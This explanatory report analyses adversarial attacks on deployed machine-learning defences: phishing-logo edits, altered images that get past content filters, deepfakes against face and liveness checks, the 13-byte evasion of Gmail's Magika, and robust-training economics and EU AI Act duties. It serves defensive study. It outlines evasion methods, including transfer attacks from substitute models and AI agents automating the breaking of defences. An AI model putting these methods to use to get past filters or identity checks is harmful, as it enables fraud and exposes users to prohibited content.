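| Change to the logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Calculated, average of five methods | 21.0% | 58.8% |
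| Calculated, most effective method | 20.0% | 52.7% |
| Different font | 13.2% | 34.7% |
| Different colour | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Logo removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |

The crude, visible edits did far more damage than any of the calculated changes. But the comparison favours the crude edits, because Ji and colleagues kept the calculated changes subtle and let the crude ones alter the whole logo. A phisher can also alter the whole logo, as long as people still trust the page. The researchers didn't test whether people trusted the altered pages, and a login page with no logo may well fool fewer people.

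### How much the missing gradients prove

None of these studies found a criminal using gradient-based attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on computer networks, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new evidence. Finding no such attacks is weaker evidence that criminals don't use them if the researchers would not have noticed them.

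Suppose someone estimates a 20% chance that criminals use gradients against a certain filter. If a study would detect this only 10% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 18%. If the study would detect it 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2%.

The July 2022 phishing data would probably have missed many such attacks. The company selected 9,000 pages about which its detector was uncertain, which excluded any phishing page that the detector confidently accepted. Adversarial examples can cause such confident errors, as they did in the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. Attackers who stopped altering a page as soon as it crossed the detector's threshold would have been easier to find.

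The search for altered pornography was better because the researchers tested whether their software could find calculated examples. But they looked only for faint changes that fooled all four detectors, so they could have missed a picture calculated to fool only Baidu's filter. The advertisers also had no reason to keep their changes faint. If one of them had used a program to calculate strong noise, the result would have looked like the noisy pictures that made up almost half the collection.

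A picture also doesn't show how someone chose its pixels. Apruzzese and colleagues call proving that attackers used gradients a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a nearly impossible proof, and they want researchers to develop forensic methods for it. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with ["We cannot prove it (yet)"](S6), which is more cautious than the paper's title.

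Attackers can also use adversarial machine learning without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker whose random trial and error still produces adversarial examples. The sceptics' evidence is stronger against the claim that criminals calculate gradients than against the broader claim that they automate their guesses.

### Whether crude attacks are a reason for less concern

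The success of crude edits is concerning because an attacker who can get through with a blurred logo or a noisy picture needs no expertise, no access to the model and hardly any money. These studies therefore support premises 1 and 2 for ordinary edits, and the pictures that remained on public forums support premise 3. The advertisers persisted for several months, which suggests that premise 4 held for them as well.

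This doesn't make calculated attacks a greater worry, because attackers can use the easiest method that works, and blocking a harder one doesn't stop them. A filter that resists faint calculated changes may still be fooled by rotation or a sticker, since adversarial training usually covers only small changes to each pixel. Operators should start with the edits that criminals already use.

Attackers might change their behaviour, though, if filters learned to handle blur, noise and altered logos. Some would give up, some would switch to a platform with a weaker filter, and some might start calculating their edits, which criminals have had little reason to do while guessing works. The sceptics' observations describe attackers' choices against the filters of 2018 to 2023, so they don't show what the same people would do against better ones.

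### When a more robust model is worth its price

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies should not respond to adversarial attacks by making their models more robust. They compare the attacks a robust model would stop with the extra mistakes it would make on ordinary inputs.

Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Let *k* be the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one handles attacks as accurately as other inputs. The two models then cost the same when

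*kp*(*A* − *z*) = (1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is the harm avoided by stopping attacks, and the right side is the harm from the extra mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, *k* = 1 and the equation reduces to *z* = *pA*. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the robust model can be up to about 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

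For attacks as rare as the altered advertisements in the Chinese collection, about one in 1,000 inputs, the permissible loss is only about a tenth of a percentage point if both kinds of error are equally harmful. Even that figure is too high, because robust training would do little against many of those advertisements. The relevant *p* is the share of attacks that the training would stop, and nobody has measured that share for calculated changes.

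The formula leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Ten-step adversarial training increases it only elevenfold, so their case against robust training looks weaker if that method is good enough. The accuracy argument doesn't depend on how much computation training takes.

One classification sorts attacks by the attacker's aim and knowledge of the model, then places the nine resulting combinations into four groups. Attacks in the first group are realistic and justify a robust model. Those in the second are realistic only if the company is negligent, and those in the third are impractical because of the information they require. Attacks in the fourth can be dealt with by readily available means, without changing the model.

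They then apply this approach to the alleged real-world cases they found, though they describe the evidence for these as limited. A well-known incident may not involve an algorithmic attack. For example, the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist posts were ordinary people looking for weaknesses. Raff and colleagues count such incidents as a real risk to companies, but training the model to resist small calculated changes wouldn't have prevented this one.

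The argument works best for a company that can reduce the damage in some other way. It is less reassuring for an operator whose filter already misses crude edits. That operator may not need adversarial training, but it does need a filter that recognises the altered pictures its users post.

### What automation would change

If engineering is the main expense, as Berlin says, cheaper programming could make calculated attacks more attractive. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code) can independently break published defences against adversarial examples. An agent that can do this reliably would replace some of the expert labour that such attacks have required. A company's filter is a different target because the company doesn't publish its code.

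Suppose, using invented figures, that a crude edit costs one cent per attempt and passes 10% of the time, so each success costs ten cents. A calculated edit costs two cents per attempt and passes 80% of the time, so each success costs 2.5 cents, but someone must first spend $20,000 on the tool. The savings cover that cost only after about 267,000 successes. If an agent can build the tool for $200, they cover it after about 2,700, which a medium-sized spam operation might reach.

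But agents can also improve guessing. If an agent raises the crude edit's pass rate from 10% to 40%, each success costs 2.5 cents and the calculated edit never recovers its cost. Jian and colleagues' results on Chinese text filters fit this possibility, because most of their language model's rewrites got past leading models without the use of gradients. Automation may therefore increase evasion even if the sceptics are right that attackers don't need gradients.

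Both kinds of attack also need feedback, and an agent can't make that easier to get by writing better code. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers of Facebook's spam filter are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and the result of a post's checks doesn't come back immediately. A spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it or what to change. Every test also risks an account, so an agent that needs hundreds of attempts may need a large supply of accounts.

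## How far the surrounding system limits the damage

A model can fail, for example by accepting a fake face, without the service failing, which happens when somebody comes to harm, as when money leaves an account or users see a prohibited picture. The service can also fail when the model gives the right output. A reporter used an artificial voice to get her bank balance but couldn't change her PIN with it, while the supplement shop in Hong Kong opened accounts with its customers' real faces, so no face check gave a wrong result. Premise 5, that the defences in use leave a material success rate, is therefore best tested on the whole service.

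### How two checks combine

Suppose a fake of an account holder must pass both a face matcher and liveness detection to get in, and fakes pass the matcher 60% of the time and liveness detection 10% of the time. Testing the two checks separately shows only that between 0% and 10% of fakes get in. The rate is 10% if every fake that passes liveness detection also matches, and zero if none of them do. If the two checks fail independently, it is 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%.

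The true rate will often be above 6%, because a sharp, well-lit fake does better on both checks. Suppose half the fakes are good ones, which match 90% of the time and pass liveness detection 19% of the time, and the other half are poor, with rates of 30% and 1%. The averages are still 60% and 10%. But even if the checks are independent within each group, the good fakes get in 17.1% of the time and the poor ones 0.3%, so the overall rate is 8.7%. An attacker who makes only good fakes gets in 17.1% of the time, above the 10% ceiling, because that ceiling applied only to the mixture of good and poor fakes.

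Injection makes the checks' errors even less likely to be independent. The matcher, the liveness network and any deepfake detector all read the same frames, so an attacker who controls the video stream can prepare one video that passes all of them, perhaps by practising on openly available models. Adding another network may still help, as combining four algorithms did in NIST's tests, but multiplying the error rates will overstate the protection.

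A check on something other than the picture, such as a secret key in the customer's phone, is more useful because a better picture doesn't help to defeat it. Even then, one theft can give an attacker everything needed to pass both checks. The Ukrainian group, for example, had its victims' login codes before it faked their faces.

### Attempt limits and hidden scores

The table shows the chance of at least one success if every try is independent. The five-try column matches the FIDO Alliance's limit, and the last two columns match NIST's limits for systems with liveness detection.

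| Success rate per try | One try | Five tries | Ten tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 6% | 6% | 27% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 0.6% | 0.6% | 3% | 6% | 45% |

If each try has a 6% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker with ten tries gets in about 46% of the time. The bank could reduce that to about 6% either by making the checks ten times harder to fool or by allowing only one try, so the attempt limit matters as much as the model. Repeated tries with the same fake are seldom independent, which helps the bank, but an attacker can prepare several different fakes.

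After the tenth failure, NIST requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each try, so the remaining 90 tries could take only 45 minutes. These limits work well against a stranger who has a one in 10,000 chance per try, but hardly slow down someone whose fake works 6% of the time.

A stricter limit on tries locks out more genuine customers. If the system wrongly rejects 10% of genuine tries, a limit of one would lock out a tenth of customers at each login. With three tries, only one customer in 1,000 would fail every time if the errors were independent, but the attacker's chance would rise to 17%. Attackers can also lock a customer out by failing on purpose. To reduce this risk, NIST suggests tests that block automated programs, delays that grow with each failure, and checks on the location and timing of requests.

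Limits on each account do little against someone with many stolen identities. If 6% of attempts succeed, one attempt in each of 1,000 names would yield about 60 accounts. The bank can also limit attempts from one device or phone number, but the suspect in Murcia had 24 devices and more than 320 phone lines.

Hiding the system's score makes it harder for an attacker to use the live system to calculate a manipulated input. Raff and colleagues recommend that a face-recognition service return only "match" or "no match". Ten such answers can distinguish at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities, which is very little guidance for choosing tens of thousands of pixel values. But an attacker can still submit an ordinary deepfake or an input calculated on another model, because neither requires the live system's score.

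Secrecy also fails when a company gives the model to its users. Raff and colleagues describe a case in which outsiders extracted enough information from an antivirus product to disguise malicious files. They consider a more robust model one of the few viable remedies in that case, because the company couldn't limit or monitor how people used their own copies.

They also recommend retraining models regularly, for instance every three months, so that an attack computed against the old version stops working. Retraining is unlikely to help much against a good deepfake, which relies more on the victim's likeness than on the details of one network.

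### Binding the login to a device and a camera

If login requires a key bound to the customer's phone, an attacker who can fool the face check also needs access to that key. When the customer registers the phone, it creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in protected hardware and sends the public one to the bank. At each login, the bank sends the phone a random number. The phone checks the customer's face and, if it matches, signs the number with the private key. The bank then verifies the signature with the public key.

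In this arrangement the bank never receives a picture of her face, so an attacker in another country has no face check to fool. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old login. In some systems the signature also covers the bank's web address, which stops a fake website from passing the signature on to the real bank. Someone who steals the phone still has to get past its face check, and would then reach only one customer's accounts.

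NIST requires a physical device alongside biometrics partly because anyone can photograph a face, so it is not a secret. The same idea can protect telephone banking. Raff and colleagues suggest accepting a voice only from a registered device, such as a specific phone number. This rule would not have blocked the BBC reporter's test, because she called from her registered phone.

A bank that relies on a key stored on the customer's phone is most vulnerable in its process for replacing a lost phone. If a selfie is enough to register a new phone, an attacker can submit a fake selfie without needing the old phone. Some keys can also be copied between devices through an online service, so an attacker who takes over the customer's account with that service may obtain the key.

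Some devices can also provide an attestation, a signed statement about the device and its sensors, which helps the bank reject video from a program that imitates a camera. For federal logins that compare faces on a central server, NIST requires the operator to authenticate the camera or device before it takes the picture and to protect its connection to the server. Liveness detection is still necessary, as it is with signed pictures.

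### Opening an account from a distance

Remote account opening lacks most of these protections, because the applicant isn't a customer yet.

| | Login on a registered phone | Opening an account remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted device | The phone that holds the customer's key | None |
| Earlier sample of the face | Template made at enrolment | Photograph on a document that the applicant supplies |
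| Account history | Often months or years | None |
| What an attacker needs for each extra account | Another stolen phone | Another stolen identity |

The last row matters most for large-scale fraud. Copies of identity documents are much easier to collect in bulk than unlocked phones, and the man who defrauded ABN AMRO collected them by advertising a flat. A strong face login doesn't stop a fraudster from opening an account in someone's name at a bank that person has never used.

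For the Chinese tax platform, Raff and colleagues suggest registering users in person and giving each a cryptographic key. Staff could then see who was applying, and later logins would require the key. Raff and colleagues also suggest fingerprints as a more reliable biometric than faces. This is less convincing for remote checks, because an attacker who can replace the picture from a phone's camera may also be able to replace the data from its fingerprint reader.

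A bank that wants to keep accepting remote applications can limit what new accounts may do. If 60 fraudulent accounts get through and each can send out £5,000 before anyone notices, the total is £300,000. A limit of £200 per account reduces that to £12,000 with no change to the face check, though the limit also applies to honest new customers.

### What can still help after the check has failed

A second factor for large payments gives the bank another chance to stop an intruder. It needs to be something other than a second face check, since the gang behind the Hong Kong supplement shop got past repeated face checks by inviting its victims back. A key in the customer's phone would stop an intruder who has only a deepfake, but not a customer who believes a fraudster and approves the payment herself. Smaller payments also go through without the extra check.

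An account's history can help reveal an intruder who has fooled the face and voice checks. A login from a new country at four in the morning, followed by a transfer to an unfamiliar recipient, is suspicious even if the face and voice match. NIST allows verifiers to use the location, timing and browser details of requests in this way. A new account, however, has no history to compare with. Genuine customers also travel and pay new people, so a bank can't treat every unusual login or payment as fraud.

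Human reviewers notice some things software misses, such as the mismatch between a woman's passport and a man's selfie at ABN AMRO. But companies usually send them only the cases the software flags as doubtful, so they never see fakes it accepted with high confidence. They therefore correct false alarms much better than they catch attacks the software missed.

Reviewers also have to examine a random sample of what the model accepted to find the attacks it missed. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits because they give a probable upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If reviewers examine 3,000 accepted applications and find no fakes, the true share is probably below 0.1%. That could still mean as many as 100 fakes among 100,000 accepted applications. The estimate also depends on the reviewers recognising the fakes they see.

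When a picture gets past a content filter, taking it down later limits how many people see it. If an advertisement attracts 1,000 views an hour, removing it after two hours instead of two days prevents 46,000 views. Banning the account also makes the next attempt harder. Baidu banned or deleted most of the Tieba accounts in the altered-pornography study, but the advertisers had already shown their pictures to the public. Takedown helps least when a single view does serious harm, or when someone can save a copy and share it elsewhere. A bank has even less time to act, because it may be unable to recover a payment once the money has moved on.

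Better models are still necessary, even with these outside controls. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should rely on such controls first, but make an exception for governments, banks, and companies whose models many customers build into their own products. Attackers have much more to gain from these targets, and fooling the model may become the easiest remaining attack once other routes are closed.

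### A defence built into Gmail

A model can also matter a great deal without making the final decision. Gmail first scans attachments quickly for known malicious software. A neural network called Magika then helps identify each attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to a specialised scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, tested what happened if an attacker fooled Magika. The specialised scanners could then miss a malicious file even if they worked perfectly, because the right one would never receive it.

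Google had published Magika, and Gmail used a version with the same weights, so the attacker had white-box access. The network reads only 1,536 bytes from each file, whatever its size. Changing 13 of those bytes disguised the file type in 90% of cases across seven common formats, and each file still worked as before.

That 90% is the success rate against Magika alone. Gmail had other rules and scanners, some of which ran before Magika. With permission, the researchers still got one malicious file through the whole service to their own account. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed and changed it to avoid other checks. The test proves that the service could fail but doesn't measure how often it would.

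Google then stopped using the public weights in Gmail. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point limited an attacker who practised on one substitute network to a 35% success rate with 10 changed bytes. But an attacker who trained many substitutes and fooled them all at once did nearly as well as one with the real weights. Adversarial training meant to withstand 15 changed bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

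The defence Google deployed scrambles the file's bytes before the network reads them. It uses a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten rounds. One round leaves enough of the pattern for the network to recognise the file type, but an attacker without the key can't train a close copy of the network. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

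| Version of Magika | What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The actual weights | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained, no other defence | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| With secret scrambling | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

The first and last rows aren't directly comparable, because the attacker knew the weights before the defence was added but had to rely on transfer from substitutes afterwards. But secret weights alone don't explain the improvement, since attacks using many substitutes had already defeated a network with secret weights and no other defence. The scrambling therefore adds protection against this kind of attack.

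The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by obtaining both the weights and the key, or by sending enough test files. Changing more bytes also raises the success rate, and since nobody has to look at the file, an attacker has little reason to keep the changes few. The researchers aimed to ensure that Magika was not the weakest part of Gmail's defences, and they do not claim to have solved the general problem. They are also unsure whether the method would suit harder tasks such as face matching, which relies on much subtler patterns than identifying file types does, because scrambling might destroy those patterns.

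### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate robustness and cybersecurity rules for general-purpose AI models and for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's measures must address, "where appropriate", inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion"). This wording doesn't require the change to be small or a person to judge the input the same way as before, so it could also cover a printed photograph meant to fool a liveness network.

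Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The duty applies to the whole system, so limits on attempts and checks on the camera should count as well as changes to the model. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, and the Commission is to encourage common methods of measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and recommends that the technical standards better connect the legal terms with machine-learning research.

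Most face and voice logins fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database for a face from a security camera. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, according to Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024). The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives phone unlocking, bank logins and calls to a bank's customer service as examples outside the high-risk biometric category, and also excludes facial age estimation and content moderation.

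The same exclusion probably covers a selfie check at account opening, which compares one face with one document, even though the surrounding controls are weakest at that stage. The classification is still somewhat uncertain. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and a consultation on them closed on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

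The duties for systems on the high-risk list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 15 will therefore not apply for more than a year to police face-search systems, which wanted people have an obvious reason to try to evade.
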